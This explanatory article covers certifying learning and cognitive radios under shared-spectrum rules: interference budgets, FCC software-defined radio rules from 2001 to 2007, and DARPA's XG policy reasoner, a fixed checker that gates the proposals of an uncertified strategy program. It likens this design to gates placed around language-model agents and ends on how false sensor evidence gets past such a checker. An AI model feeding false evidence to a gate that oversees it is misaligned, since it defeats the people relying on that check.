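# Certifying learning radios that must obey shared-spectrum rules after deployment

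## Interference rules and what a certification test can show

In spectrum sharing, services with unequal rights use the same band of radio frequencies. The senior user, such as a weather radar, a satellite ground station or a television broadcaster, is called the incumbent. A newer radio may transmit in the band as a secondary user only if it protects the incumbent's reception. Before such a radio goes on sale, its maker normally needs certification, which is approval of the model based on documents and tests of samples.

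Certification was developed for radios whose behaviour the maker had fixed at the factory. Later designs fix less in advance. An adaptive radio changes frequency, power or timing by fixed, programmed rules. A cognitive radio, which the engineer Joseph Mitola proposed in 1998, senses its surroundings, or receives information about them, and chooses how to transmit accordingly. A learning radio follows a decision rule produced by training, which may continue in use. A laboratory can test a sample of any of these radios as delivered, but it is harder to establish whether the result still holds in untested places or after the software has changed. Regulators and engineers have worked on this problem since 2001.

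### Power at the receiver

A transmitter feeds its antenna a current that oscillates at some frequency, measured in hertz (cycles per second). A band is a range of frequencies. Two transmissions can interfere with each other when their frequencies overlap and one receiver picks up both. How much they interfere depends on their power, and radio powers vary so widely that engineers use a logarithmic scale for them. Decibels (dB) express the ratio between two powers, so 10 dB is a factor of ten and 20 dB is a factor of a hundred. A power in dBm is its ratio to one milliwatt, expressed in decibels, so 0 dBm is one milliwatt and 30 dBm is one watt.

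Antennas concentrate energy in some directions. The usual measure of what leaves one in a given direction is the equivalent isotropically radiated power, or e.i.r.p.: the power supplied to the antenna times its gain over an antenna that radiates equally all round, as eCFR's *Terms and definitions*, in the US government's online code of regulations, puts it. On the way to a receiver the signal then weakens. With nothing in between, the path loss is

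L = 32.4 + 20 log₁₀(d) + 20 log₁₀(f)

where L is in dB, d is the distance in kilometres and f the frequency in megahertz. Doubling the distance costs 6 dB. Hills, walls and the curve of the Earth add to the loss, often by tens of decibels.

A received signal has to stand out from noise. Warm matter gives off random radio energy, and the receiver's own electronics add more. The total noise power is N = kTB, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the noise temperature of the receiving system and B is its bandwidth. Unwanted transmissions add to that noise.

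The harm from interference occurs at the incumbent's receiver. *Radio Interference*, from the ITU (the United Nations agency for telecommunications), reproduces the treaty definition of interference as the effect of unwanted energy on reception. The same one-watt transmission may be harmless near a television set with a strong local signal but ruin reception at a nearby dish picking up a signal from a satellite 36,000 km away.

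### A worked interference budget

Take a satellite ground station with a noise temperature of 150 K and a channel 36 MHz wide. Its noise power is

N = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 150 × 36,000,000 ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts, or about −101.3 dBm.

Suppose the regulator limits unwanted power to −111.3 dBm, which is 10 dB below the noise. Interference at that level raises the total noise by a tenth, or 0.4 dB. The −111.3 dBm limit is the station's interference budget, the most unwanted power its receiver must accept from all transmitters combined.

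If a single secondary user transmits at 3,700 MHz with an e.i.r.p. of one watt (30 dBm), and the dish, which points at the sky, has a gain of 0 dB towards it, the path loss must be at least 30 − (−111.3) = 141.3 dB. In free space, that requires a distance of 75 km. Real terrain would usually provide the same loss over a much shorter distance, but a regulator who cannot rely on terrain must assume 75 km. At 1 km, the free-space loss is only 103.8 dB, so the radio could transmit no more than about 0.18 milliwatts.

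With ten equal transmitters, the received powers add in watts, so each may deliver a tenth of the budget, or −121.3 dBm. All ten can stay 75 km away if each reduces its power to 0.1 watt. At one watt each, they must be about 237 km away, assuming free-space propagation. An eleventh radio at the same received level puts the total 0.4 dB over the limit. A hundred such radios would together match the receiver's own noise, although each one, measured alone, is 10 dB below the limit.

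### When interference counts as harmful

The law forbids only harmful interference, which the ITU's treaty and US rules both define as interference that endangers a radionavigation or other safety service, or that "seriously degrades, obstructs, or repeatedly interrupts" another service operating within the rules. *The Untold History of "Harmful Interference"* (Tenhula and Frank, 2025) reports that regulators adopted the definition in the late 1940s and have changed it only slightly since, though critics often call it vague. US rules on priority among spectrum users depend on this definition. CommLawBlog's *Finding the harm in harmful interference* (2009) explains that secondary users may not cause harmful interference to primary users and must accept any interference they receive from them, while unlicensed devices rank below both.

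This vagueness is hard to remove through engineering. In *Sharing Spectrum through Spectrum Policy Reform and Cognitive Radio*, Peha argues that all transmissions interfere, so asking whether a new device interferes with television is the wrong question. An engineer can demonstrate safety for a system that works as long as its signal exceeds a known threshold by a wide margin. Broadcasting does not have that margin everywhere. In some places at the edge of coverage, the signal is only just good enough, and a receiver there loses the picture with the slightest added interference. The question is therefore how much coverage a broadcaster may lose, whether 10%, 1% or 0.1%, and Peha calls the choice largely subjective.

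Because a laboratory cannot measure "seriously degrades", regulators convert the legal standard into numbers it can test, such as a power ceiling, a detection threshold or a separation distance. A radio can meet all these limits and still cause harmful interference if regulators guessed wrong about distance, terrain or crowding when they set them.

### From one sample to every unit sold

The United States serves as the example here because its regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), publishes its procedure in detail. Private laboratories do the testing. Under the FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), a laboratory seeking recognition submits its accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for competence and impartiality in testing. Whoever performed or authorised the tests must sign the data and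 attest to their accuracy. The measurements listed in eCFR's *Equipment Authorization Procedures* all describe a single transmitter on a bench. They are power output, modulation, occupied bandwidth, frequency stability and spurious emissions, meaning energy outside the intended channel.

The maker sends these results, with a technical description and signed statements, to a Telecommunication Certification Body, a private organisation that reviews the file and issues the grant. For new and evolving technologies, the body must first obtain guidance from the FCC, which may ask for samples and further tests. The FCC acknowledged in an April 2026 order that this wait can last several months (Federal Register, 2026).

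The FCC's *Requirements for Telecommunication Certification Bodies* (2020) normally bases certification on "no more than one unmodified representative sample" of each product type. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification* rule, the grant then covers every identical unit the maker later sells. The Code's *Identical defined* rule allows for the variation expected in quantity production. For a circuit with a crystal and a filter, one compliant sample is good evidence that the other units comply, because the parts vary within known tolerances and a unit that leaves the factory on frequency tends to stay there.

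Checks after certification are limited. Certification bodies must retest a portion of the products they have approved; the 2026 order mentions a quota of five percent of a body's grants and acknowledges confusion over how to count it. In *FCC's OET Seeks Comment on Revisions to Post-Market Surveillance Procedures (2026)*, the agency's engineering office observed that most of these devices go back to the laboratory that did the original test. It also asked whether some should be tested "out of the box" instead of only in the maker's test mode. The second point matters more for radios that choose how to transmit, because a test mode typically holds the transmitter on one channel at one power so that instruments can measure it. The software that would normally choose the channel and power therefore does not affect the result.

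Test reports can be wrong even for products that never change. In June 2026 the FCC tentatively found that a laboratory in Dongguan, China, had submitted 33 incorrect or falsified reports, with identical data for different products. The laboratory did not dispute the initial findings, named 21 more affected products and blamed poor review by its staff. A month later the FCC opened a case against a second laboratory over duplicated results for 40 products. On October 29 the commissioners voted to bar all Chinese laboratories. *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026) reports that those laboratories had tested more than 82 percent of the devices newly approved in 2025. The ban takes effect in December 2028, according to *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (Evertiq, 2026). National security drove much of the decision to ban them,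 and problems at two laboratories are weak evidence about the accuracy of the rest.

### Adaptation, updates and continued learning

Test results from a sample apply to the product only if each unit is like the sample when sold and stays that way, and if the laboratory tests brought out the behaviour that matters in use. Different kinds of change undermine different conditions.

When a radio's adaptation is programmed in advance, every unit sold carries the same fixed rules as the sample that was tested. The test may still miss some of the radio's behavior, because the same code may respond differently to a signal or location that no technician tried. Engineers can at least read fixed code and work out its responses, and a fault found in one unit is present in all of them. The same applies to a radio that learned before sale and then stopped, except that its decision rule may be far harder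 to read.

The second part no longer holds after a software update, because the units in the field then differ from the one tested. eCFR's *Changes in certificated equipment* sets requirements according to what the update does. Software that doesn't affect radio emissions needs no filing. If new software takes a software-defined radio outside its approved frequency range, modulation type or maximum power, or alters the circumstances under which it transmits in accordance with the rules, the change is a "Class III permissive change". The maker must then file a description of the change and test results with the new software loaded, and may not load the software into equipment until the change is officially acknowledged. This procedure suits updates because each one has a date and a version number, and the maker can give the new version to a laboratory.

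Continued learning involves no such event. The radio's behaviour changes in small steps, perhaps every few seconds, and each unit changes according to its own experience. Two radios from the same production line, one in a harbour and one in an office block, can end up with different decision rules, so retesting one reveals little about the other. Even if both matched the tested sample when sold, the laboratory could not have observed behaviour they had yet to learn. The American rule has no separate provision for this. If a change in learned parameters counts as a change of software, a radio whose training alters when it transmits would need approval before every step, which would defeat the purpose of learning in use. If it does not count, the radio's behaviour can drift far from that of the tested sample without any filing.

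### Hidden nodes and crowds

Some failures can occur even if the radio doesn't change. Sensing means listening for an incumbent's signal to decide whether a channel is free. It measures conditions at the secondary user's antenna, but the harm occurs at the incumbent's receiver.

In this example, a television transmitter at kilometre 0 of a straight road sends one kilowatt (60 dBm) at 600 MHz. A ridge crosses the road at kilometre 39. A secondary user sits in the valley behind it at kilometre 40, and a house stands on the next slope at kilometre 42, high enough to have a line of sight over the ridge. The example ignores antenna gains and assumes that the ridge adds 35 dB of loss for anything in the valley.

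- The house receives the broadcast at about −60 dBm, a good signal.
- The secondary user receives it at about −95 dBm. If its detection threshold is −90 dBm, it treats the channel as free.
- It then transmits a tenth of a watt (20 dBm). Over 2 km of open air the signal loses 94 dB and reaches the house at −74 dBm.

The wanted signal at the house is now only about 14 dB above the unwanted one, so a receiver that needs 20 dB loses the picture. The household's directional antenna doesn't help because the secondary user lies in the same direction as the broadcaster. The secondary user is a hidden node, a transmitter that cannot detect an incumbent but can still disturb its reception. The radio has no defect and would pass every bench test with a −85 dBm input signal. A lower detection threshold would catch this case but cause more false alarms, and a radio using it would still miss the broadcast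 signal in a deeper valley.

A bench test can't measure crowding, for a related reason. In the satellite example, each radio's permitted share depended on how many others were transmitting and how far away they were, which can't be learned by testing one radio. A laboratory can measure one device's output and multiply it, but the multiplier comes from a forecast of sales and locations that may be wrong ten years later. Peha notes that secondary users could pool their measurements and limit their combined power, but he adds that where nobody can force every device to cooperate, protection has to hold even without cooperation.

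### Fixed limits and rules that depend on context

Interference rules therefore differ in how much a test of one device can establish. A fixed emission limit, such as "never more than one watt" or "nothing above 5,850 MHz", applies only to what leaves the antenna. A filter or a cap on the power amplifier can enforce it whatever the software requests, as long as no software can alter the filter or the cap. Certification works well for such limits, and about equally well whether a programmer or a training process wrote the decision rule. A more elaborate limit applies to a military frequency-hopping radio that the US government allows to operate between 960 and 1215 MHz, an aircraft navigation band, on condition that it causes no interference there. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Harmful interference to radionavigation land stations or aeronautical mobile route service stations* requires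 the radio to stop transmitting automatically if the hopping fails.

A context-dependent rule refers to conditions outside the radio. Such rules may require radios to leave a channel that a radar is using, stay silent within 30 km of a ground station, or keep their combined power below −111.3 dBm. The same transmission can be lawful at noon and unlawful at one o'clock, when a radar starts up, so no filter can distinguish the two cases.

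According to Peha, secondary users that do not coordinate with the incumbent can therefore either transmit all the time at power too low to ever cause harm, or transmit at higher power only when they have determined that it is safe. The first option requires only a fixed power limit, but that limit can be very low. In the satellite example, it is 0.18 milliwatts for one radio at 1 km, and a tenth of that for each of ten. The second option makes sharing worthwhile, but it needs reliable information about the radio's surroundings. Sensing is one source, though 5 GHz Wi-Fi equipment that was required to detect weather radars still disturbed some of them. Another is a spectrum database, a central service that tells radios which channels and powers they may use at their location. Peha requires a radio that relies on a database to stop transmitting when its copy of the data is too old. A laboratory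 can test that shut-off on a single sample, but it cannot test whether the database lists every receiver that needs protection.

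## The first US rules for software-defined and cognitive radios, 2001–2007

Until 2001, a maker that changed the frequency, power or modulation (the way a signal carries information) of a certified transmitter had to certify it again. This suited the equipment of the time, because moving a transmitter to another band meant altering its circuits, and the FCC (2001) reasoned that the result was essentially a new device. The maker had to file a complete application with photographs and circuit diagrams, wait for approval and put a new identification number on the label. A smaller change that did not worsen the radio's emissions, called a "Class I permissive change", needed no filing. For a "Class II" change, which worsened the emissions but kept them within the rules, the maker had to send a description and new measurements.

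In a software-defined radio, a new program can change the frequency, power or modulation while the circuits stay the same. A maker could reprogram units it had already sold, but under the old rules it needed a new approval and might have to recall the units just to replace their labels. In a proposal published in the Federal Register in January 2001, the FCC noted that nothing prohibited reprogrammable radios, but that relabelling could discourage makers from selling them to consumers. The FCC therefore aimed first to remove this obstacle, but it also had to deal with the risk that owners or intruders would reprogram a radio to transmit in someone else's band.

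### The 2001 order

The September 2001 order created a new class of equipment, the software-defined radio, whose frequency range, modulation type or maximum output power could be changed by software alone. Makers could choose whether to declare a product a software-defined radio, but could do so only in the original application.

For radios declared as software-defined, the FCC added the Class III permissive change, the procedure that still governs new software of this kind. The certification holder sent the FCC a description of the change, test results that covered human exposure to radio energy, and a $495 fee. Once the FCC acknowledged the change, the holder could load the software into new units and units already in use under the old identification number.

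Only the holder could file, because investigators use the identification number to find out who is responsible for the radio. An outside developer could either file on the holder's behalf, leaving the holder responsible, or obtain its own number and take over responsibility. Electronic labelling made the second option practical because the radio could show the number for its current software on its screen. Outside developers did not have to do either for software that did not affect emissions.

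The FCC required a test with each program that the radio would run, because it did not think anyone could yet predict a radio's emissions from the hardware or the software alone. It required tests of programs in combination only if the radio could run several at once, because their signals might then mix and produce emissions on other frequencies. For a similar reason, it barred Class III changes to radios that had already had Class II hardware changes.

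Makers also had to ensure that a radio would load only approved software, and that this software would not let the user operate outside the approved frequencies, power levels or modulation types. The FCC let makers choose the method. Industry groups were still working on standards for encryption and digital signatures, and the agency feared that prescribing a method would burden makers and hold back better methods.

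The FCC refused to let manufacturers approve their own radios, and for at least six months it also barred the private certification bodies that handled ordinary equipment from approving them. But it planned no additional enforcement, because it saw "no reason at this time to expect significant compliance problems".

### Compulsory security in 2005

More than two years later, no maker had applied. The FCC's *Notice of Proposed Rule Making and Order* (2003) reported that the agency had certified devices that met the definition but whose makers had not declared them. The security duty covered only declared radios, so the FCC did not know whether these devices had any protection against unauthorised software. Declaring a radio brought faster approval of later changes, but makers evidently did not think this justified having to secure the radio and possibly hand over its source code (the program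 text that programmers write).

The FCC's *Cognitive Radio Technologies and Software Defined Radios* (2005) therefore made the scheme compulsory only for radios whose makers intended or expected outsiders to modify the software that controls transmission. Most mobile phones and Wi-Fi equipment remained outside it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal government's own use of spectrum, was most worried about remote reprogramming, which could alter large numbers of transmitters at once. Its *Comments of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (2005) had proposed compulsory declaration only for remotely programmable radios whose hardware could reach specially protected or exclusively federal bands. The FCC rejected a test based on remote modification in large numbers as too difficult to apply, and added that a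 single unsecured radio could interfere with users in many bands, including those of the emergency services.

The FCC also widened the definition of a software-defined radio to cover software that can alter "the circumstances under which the transmitter operates in accordance with Commission rules". It was concerned with dynamic frequency selection (DFS), which 5 GHz Wi-Fi equipment uses to detect radars and leave their channels. An update could disable DFS without changing the radio's frequency range, modulation or maximum power, so the 2001 definition would not have covered it. Under the new wording, such a change to a software-defined radio required a Class III filing with new test results.

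The FCC gave examples of acceptable security methods, such as electronic signatures or a private network that lets only authenticated users download software, but it would not promise leniency to makers that used them. It agreed with Intel that such a promise would be counterproductive, because makers would build in the listed features and have little reason to do better. If users could easily modify a radio, the FCC expected its maker to stop selling it at once and correct the problem in future units. NTIA wanted the FCC to consider, as a long-term goal, requiring "Protection Profiles", which are formal statements of the security that a type of product needs against specified threats. The FCC put this off until the industry had done more work on the profiles.

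Some products went through the new procedure. John Giacomoni and Douglas Sicker, computer scientists at the University of Colorado, mentioned in Aviation Today that the FCC had certified a software-defined mobile-phone base station made by the company Vanu. Cisco, the network equipment maker, announced that the Aironet 1240AG would be its first access point that customers could upgrade in the field as a software-defined radio.

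### Source code and operational descriptions as evidence

Under the 2001 order, the FCC could demand a copy of the software that controlled a radio's emissions, and the maker had 14 days to supply it. The agency did not intend to ask routinely, because reading the code would take its staff a long time and might not show whether a device complied.

By 2003 it objected more specifically that an examiner couldn't simply compare the program inside a radio with the source code on file. A compiler has translated that program into machine instructions, and the loading process may change it again. Even a proven difference might not show an unauthorised change, since makers may, without telling anyone, revise code that has no effect on emissions. NTIA agreed that examining software was a poor way to find unauthorised changes.

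In 2005 the FCC dropped the requirement and instead had applicants supply a high-level operational description or flow diagram showing how the software controls frequency, power and modulation, and how the radio keeps out unauthorised software. The FCC compared this to the block diagrams and circuit descriptions that makers of hardware radios already filed. It automatically kept the descriptions confidential to protect trade secrets and to avoid helping anyone defeat the security.

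The FCC's case against source code is convincing on tampering. But source code can also help an examiner work out what an approved program will do in a situation nobody has tested, and a summary is a poor substitute for that. Suppose a radio must leave a channel when it receives radar pulses above a certain power. Its flow diagram has three steps: measure the power, compare it with the threshold, and leave if it is higher. The radar sends a one-microsecond pulse every millisecond. A program that measures power over one microsecond, the interval that NTIA gives for DFS, can register the full strength of a pulse. A program that averages over ten milliseconds registers a thousandth of that, or 30 dB less, so it will miss a radar whose pulses arrive 20 dB above the threshold. The same flow diagram describes both programs accurately. An examiner with the source code could find the averaging period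 in a few lines. A laboratory could also catch the fault if it tested the radio with short pulses rather than a steady signal.

Source code does not show how the receiver's circuits respond to a weak pulse, and the examiner still has to trust that the radio runs the code on file. An operational description has both weaknesses and also leaves out whatever its author considered too minor to include.

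### The 2007 reconsideration

Two petitions led the FCC to revisit the rules. Cisco asked which radios manufacturers had to certify as software-defined. The definition covered almost any modern transmitter, but the certification requirement applied only to those that outsiders were expected to modify. In *Cognitive Radio Technologies and Software Defined Radios* (2007), the FCC explained that this difference was intentional and added a sentence to the definition to make it clear.

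Cisco also asked about open-source software such as Linux, whose licences may require a company that modifies the code to publish its version. If that code included the security functions, the company might have to publish them too. The FCC answered that makers should not intentionally publish the "distinctive elements" of their security measures if doing so would make the measures easier to defeat. It added that a system wholly dependent on open-source elements "will have a high burden to demonstrate that ...".

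The second petition came from Marcus Spectrum Solutions, a consultancy whose founder had worked at the FCC. It asked whether the agency could still obtain source code. The FCC replied that its staff could request any component of a radio, including software, when they needed it for certification. It said it expected requests for source code to be "extremely rare". It also confirmed that most amateur radio equipment remained exempt from certification.

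The consultancy had less success with digital-to-analogue converters, which turn a stream of numbers into an electrical signal. A buyer could connect an ordinary computer to a fast, powerful converter and have a working transmitter, although nobody had sold the parts as a radio and no laboratory had tested the combination. The FCC had raised this problem in 2003 and asked whether to keep converters above one million samples a second and 100 milliwatts off the consumer market. NTIA opposed regulating components. In 2007 the FCC declined to act because the consultancy admitted that the converters it feared were not yet on sale.

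The remark about open source drew the most criticism. Route Fifty's *Smart radios not so smart* (2007) reported that open-source advocates likened it to "security through obscurity", which means protecting a system by hiding how it works. Digital signatures, for example, can protect a radio even when its code is public. The maker signs each program with a secret key, and the radio checks the signature with a matching public key before loading the program. An attacker who has read all the checking code still cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key. The SDR Forum, the industry's association, petitioned the FCC to delete the "high burden" sentence, arguing that open-source approaches were no less secure than proprietary ones.

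The practical effect was smaller than the dispute suggests. The Software Freedom Law Center's *FCC Rules on FOSS and Software-Defined Radio* (2007) concluded that the rules did not restrict independent developers of open-source software, though it found the FCC's position more conservative than necessary. The FCC dismissed the Forum's petition in *Cognitive Radio Technologies and Software Defined Radios* (2010) because the Forum had not commented when Cisco first raised the issue. But it conceded most of the critics' technical point, explaining that it did not prohibit or wish to discourage open source and that an applicant could publish its code if it showed that this would not help anyone defeat the security.

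The consultancy Marcus Spectrum Solutions raised a more basic objection in *SDR Rulemaking FINALLY Resolved* (2010), that the rules assume the maker is a "good guy". A dishonest company could win approval for a radio with harmless software, import large numbers of them, and then have an affiliate sell a program over the internet that converted them to another use. The post cites no case of this with a software-defined radio, only foreign firms that had sold high-power cordless phones on air traffic control frequencies. Still, no signature scheme can stop a maker from supplying such software, because the maker holds the key.

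### Approved software that chooses badly

A program from an honest maker can also cause interference. A valid signature shows that the maker issued the program and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the program will make good choices. The radio in the valley behind the ridge, which could not detect the television station it disturbed, might have run approved software at an approved frequency and power. The household would then have lost its picture even though the security rules had worked.

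In 2003 the FCC recognised that cognitive radios called for a different kind of test. Laboratories tested most transmitters under one or a few input conditions, but a cognitive radio might need tests with many inputs and combinations of them. For radios that listen before transmitting, the FCC suggested measuring the receiver's sensitivity and its response to standard test signals, as well as how long the radio listens and how quickly it leaves an occupied channel. For radios that rely on their location, it suggested checking what they do when they lose their position.

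NTIA supported many of these tests but warned that they would be hard to design. It was leading a group writing the tests for DFS, which had proved challenging even though NTIA called DFS a relatively simple cognitive technique. Some radios listen only in the gaps between their own data packets. Their chance of detecting a sweeping radar beam therefore depends on how much data they are carrying, so NTIA proposed testing some types at 40 to 60 percent of their data capacity. NTIA concluded that regulators should not rely on any sharing technique that laboratories cannot verify, and that the FCC should settle the measurements before allowing cognitive techniques in any band.

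The 2005 rule changes included none of the proposed tests. The FCC had said it expected, for the near future, to specify tests along with the rules for each new use of a band. This was reasonable, because a test for detecting radar is of little use in showing whether a radio can detect television. However, it left the general rules for software-defined radios with detailed provisions on who could change a program but no method for judging the program's decisions. Giacomoni and Sicker thought the flexibility of these radios strained the FCC's traditional certification process. They suggested limiting frequencies in hardware and more strictly evaluating radios that could transmit in sensitive bands, such as those used by aircraft.

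Learning widens the gap. When it announced the 2005 order, the FCC (2005) anticipated radios that would compare possible actions with those that had succeeded in the past. For such radios, signatures raise the same dilemma as filings. Requiring the maker to sign every learned value would prevent the radio from learning in use, while exempting those values would leave its choices unchecked. A designer could avoid this dilemma by signing only a small, fixed program that checks each proposed transmission against written rules. Researchers with US military funding were already developing this idea.

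## Machine-readable rules and the policy reasoner, 2002–2008

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, funded the work through a programme called neXt Generation Communications, or XG. Military planners had to clear every frequency a radio system used with each country where it would operate, while most assigned frequencies were idle at any given moment. DARPA wanted radios that could find the idle frequencies and use them without interfering with other users. The goal was a tenfold increase in spectrum access, according to the programme's manager (Marshall, 2005, *XG Communications Program Information Briefing*).

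Marshall (2002), in *Spectrum Management Protocols in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency Next Generation*, acknowledged that the research was running ahead of any regulatory framework. The engineers did not know which rules to build into the radios, so they decided to keep the rules separate from the radio's software. A regulator would write the rules as a file in a formal language, and a radio would load a different file when it crossed a border or the rules changed. DARPA (2004) released the first version of such a language that June.

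### Certifying the checker instead of the radio

A radio needs a program to interpret the rule file, and the central idea of XG was to certify that program once and leave the rest of the software free to change. Ramanathan and Partridge (2005), in *Next Generation (XG) Architecture and Protocol Development (XAP)*, a report by the contractor BBN Technologies, called this program the policy conformance reasoner. It checks only whether a proposed transmission complies with the rules. A separate program, the system strategy reasoner, searches for good frequencies and proposes transmissions. This arrangement is a policy gate, in which a fixed checker sits between the software that chooses actions and the transmitter, and blocks any action that breaks a written rule. Developers have since put similar gates around language-model agents.

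If engineers build each set of rules into each radio, regulators must approve every combination, so *m* rule sets and *n* radio designs require *m* × *n* approvals. Ramanathan and Partridge calculated that a common checker would reduce this to *m* + *n* + 1, with one approval for each rule set, each radio design and the checker. For 30 rule sets and 20 designs, that is 51 approvals instead of 600. A new rule set would need one approval instead of 20.

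Three parts of the radio would need accreditation (the programme's word for certification): the policy reasoner, the sensor and a small kernel within the radio that carries out the regulated functions. The strategy reasoner would not need it. Compliance would then not depend on whether a strategy came from a programmer, a software update or a training process. Makers would not have to file every learned value with a regulator, because the radio would never transmit on a proposal that broke the rules.

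SRI International, a research institute in California, developed the reasoner further in the programme's next phase. Wilkins, Denker and colleagues (2007), in *Policy-Based Cognitive Radios*, described how it would handle a transmission. The sensors measure what is on the air. The strategy reasoner chooses a frequency and power, and sends the policy reasoner a request that describes the radio, the proposed transmission and the evidence in its favour, such as a sensor reading or a position. The policy reasoner compares the request with the rules in force and gives one of three replies:

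- the radio may transmit;
- the radio may not transmit;
- the request is incomplete, but the radio may transmit if it meets certain conditions, which the reply lists.

A simple strategy reasoner might ignore the conditions and try the next frequency in a table, while a more capable one might reduce the radio's power or take a new measurement and then submit a new request. SRI's first working policy reasoner returned only yes or no, and in April 2007 the team was still developing the conditional reply.

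The radio must not transmit unless the policy reasoner can prove, within the time allowed, that the rules permit the transmission. This requirement also covers radios built before the rules were written. A radio that cannot supply the facts a new permission requires will miss a chance to transmit, but it will not cause interference by guessing.

Wilkins and colleagues also made the policy reasoner stateless, meaning it keeps no memory of earlier requests. They thought authorities might find a reasoner with memory nearly impossible to verify. If it stored only whether the radio had recently detected an incumbent on each of 100 channels, it could be in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different states, and a verifier would have to account for them all. The verifier would also have to consider late or incorrect updates. A stateless reasoner gives the same answer to the same request under the same rules, unless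 it runs out of time, so an investigator can replay any decision. The drawback is that the uncertified strategy reasoner must supply every relevant fact with every request.

### A listen-before-talk request in CoRaL

SRI's rule language was CoRaL, the Cognitive Radio (Policy) Language. Its rules begin with "allow if" or "disallow if", followed by conditions on things like frequency, place, time, the radio's owner or sensor readings. They state what a radio may do but not how it should do it, so the same rule can apply to radios with different software. The team based CoRaL on a restricted form of first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". The restrictions matter because in very expressive logics no program can guarantee an answer to every question.

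One of SRI's examples is a listen-before-talk rule, which lets a radio transmit only after it has listened and heard nothing strong. In ordinary notation it reads:

allow if (there is a sensor reading *s* with power(*s*) ≤ −80 dBm) and (e.i.r.p. ≤ 10 mW)

Suppose this is the only rule in force, and a radio requests permission to transmit 10 mW at 410 MHz, reporting that its sensor has detected a signal there at −72 dBm. The power is within the limit, but the rule also requires a reading of −80 dBm or less, and the only reading supplied is 8 dB too strong. The policy reasoner cannot derive a permission, so it denies the request.

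The strategy reasoner then tries 425 MHz, where the sensor measures −91 dBm, and submits a new request for 10 mW. Both conditions now hold, so the policy reasoner approves the request. If the request had left out the power, the policy reasoner would have sent a conditional reply allowing the radio to transmit with an e.i.r.p. of 10 mW or less.

Someone has to translate each rule from English into CoRaL, and it is easy to make mistakes, as SRI's own papers show. The English version of the listen-before-talk rule sets a limit of 10 mW, but the printed code gives it as 100. That is ten times too high if the unit is milliwatts, and it is ten megawatts if the unit is dBm, as the −80 in the same rule implies. The earlier draft in *Policy-Based Cognitive Radios* (Wilkins, Denker and colleagues, 2006) gave the sensing threshold as −0.8 instead of −80.

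*Demonstration of a Policy Engine for Spectrum Sharing* (Denker, Elenius and colleagues, 2007) contains a logic error. It describes a rule that opens certain frequencies during special events, but only in one region. The code joins the two conditions with "or", so it would open the frequencies in that region at any time, and everywhere during a special event. The rule was an illustration and governed no transmitter, but a properly certified reasoner would have enforced it as written. Ramanathan and Partridge expected rule writers to check the encoded version with analysis tools before publishing it, though many of those tools did not yet exist.

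The reasoner was fast enough for XG, which required an answer in less than 50 milliseconds. SRI loaded more than 50 realistic policies on an ordinary laptop and generated a request for every megahertz from 20 to 2,500 MHz, using readings from a real sensor. The reasoner handled about 200 requests a second, or one every 5 milliseconds on average. The average does not show how long the slowest answers took, but under the refusal rule, the radio would miss a chance to transmit if an answer came late, and the incumbent would be undisturbed.

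### The field test at Fort A.P. Hill

DARPA and the contractor Shared Spectrum Company tested XG radios on August 15–17, 2006, at Fort A.P. Hill, an army base in Virginia. More than a hundred people watched, including staff of the FCC and NTIA. Six minivans each carried an XG radio, which could sense and use frequencies from 225 to 600 MHz and transmitted at a tenth of a watt. The incumbent radios were several common types of military radio (the PSC-5, PRC-117, EPLRS and MicroLight) and a commercial public-safety radio.

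The testers made interference easy to cause and detect. They placed the military receivers at the edge of coverage, where one or two decibels of extra noise would cause errors. They also had one radio in a pair transmit while the other only received, so the vans passed receivers that emitted no signal to detect. The vans first drove a route with their radios fixed on the incumbents' frequencies, and error rates rose as they passed. When they repeated the route with the radios free to change frequency, error rates usually rose only slightly, if at all. Because the route was the same, distance alone cannot explain the difference. In another scenario, a jammer transmitted on each of the six permitted frequencies in turn for ten seconds, and audience members told the drivers where to go.

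McHenry, Livsics and colleagues (2007), in *XG Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Field Test Results*, judged the radios by three criteria. They had to cause no harm, form working networks and add value by using spectrum efficiently. Urgent Communications' *The future is now almost* published DARPA's results:

| Criterion | Measure | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Time to vacate a channel | 500 ms | All within 465 ms |
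| No harm | Interference | At most 3 dB | Mean 0.16 dB, maximum 0.49 dB |
| Works | Time to form a six-radio network | 30 s | All within 8.68 s |
| Works | Time for one radio to join | 5 s | All within 4.36 s |
| Works | Time to re-establish the network | 500 ms | All within 165 ms |
| Adds value | Spectrum occupancy with six radios | 60% | 85% |

If the interference figures are increases in a receiver's noise, the worst case of 0.49 dB means unwanted power equal to about 12 percent of the existing noise. The 3 dB limit would have allowed as much unwanted power as noise. The margin on vacating time was much smaller, at 35 milliseconds under a half-second limit. DARPA had chosen that limit with walkie-talkies in mind because, as Marshall told the magazine, most of them send no speech for a couple of hundred milliseconds after the user presses the button. An incumbent whose transmissions must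 be received from the very start would need a shorter limit.

A few times the XG networks did not behave as predicted, which exposed weaknesses in their algorithms. Gullies 10 to 13 metres deep also blocked so much signal that some transmitters became hidden nodes. Shared Spectrum's engineers believed that far fewer errors would have occurred if the incumbents had transmitted in both directions as they normally do, because the vans could then have detected both ends. That is reasonable for two-way military radios but not for television sets, which never transmit.

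The test also provided less evidence about the policy gate than about sensing. According to Denker and colleagues, the radios in the vans used a simpler reasoner that Shared Spectrum had developed, with a less expressive rule language. SRI demonstrated its own reasoner at the base on recorded data, so CoRaL rules did not control a live transmitter there. The scenarios compared radios that adapted with radios that did not. None of them tested whether the gate would stop a faulty strategy, which is what a regulator would most want to know before leaving the strategy uncertified. In a later XG test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, Shared Spectrum installed its software on tactical radios already in service, according to Interference Technology's *Company Successfully Demonstrates Enhanced Frequency Agile Military Radios*.

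### False evidence and ignored refusals

The policy reasoner can show that a request satisfies the rules only by assuming that the evidence in it is true, because it cannot check that evidence. A sensor that averages over too long a period, as in the earlier radar example, could report pulses of −55 dBm as −85 dBm. The reasoner would correctly apply the −80 dBm test to the reported value and allow the request, and the radio would transmit on the radar's channel.

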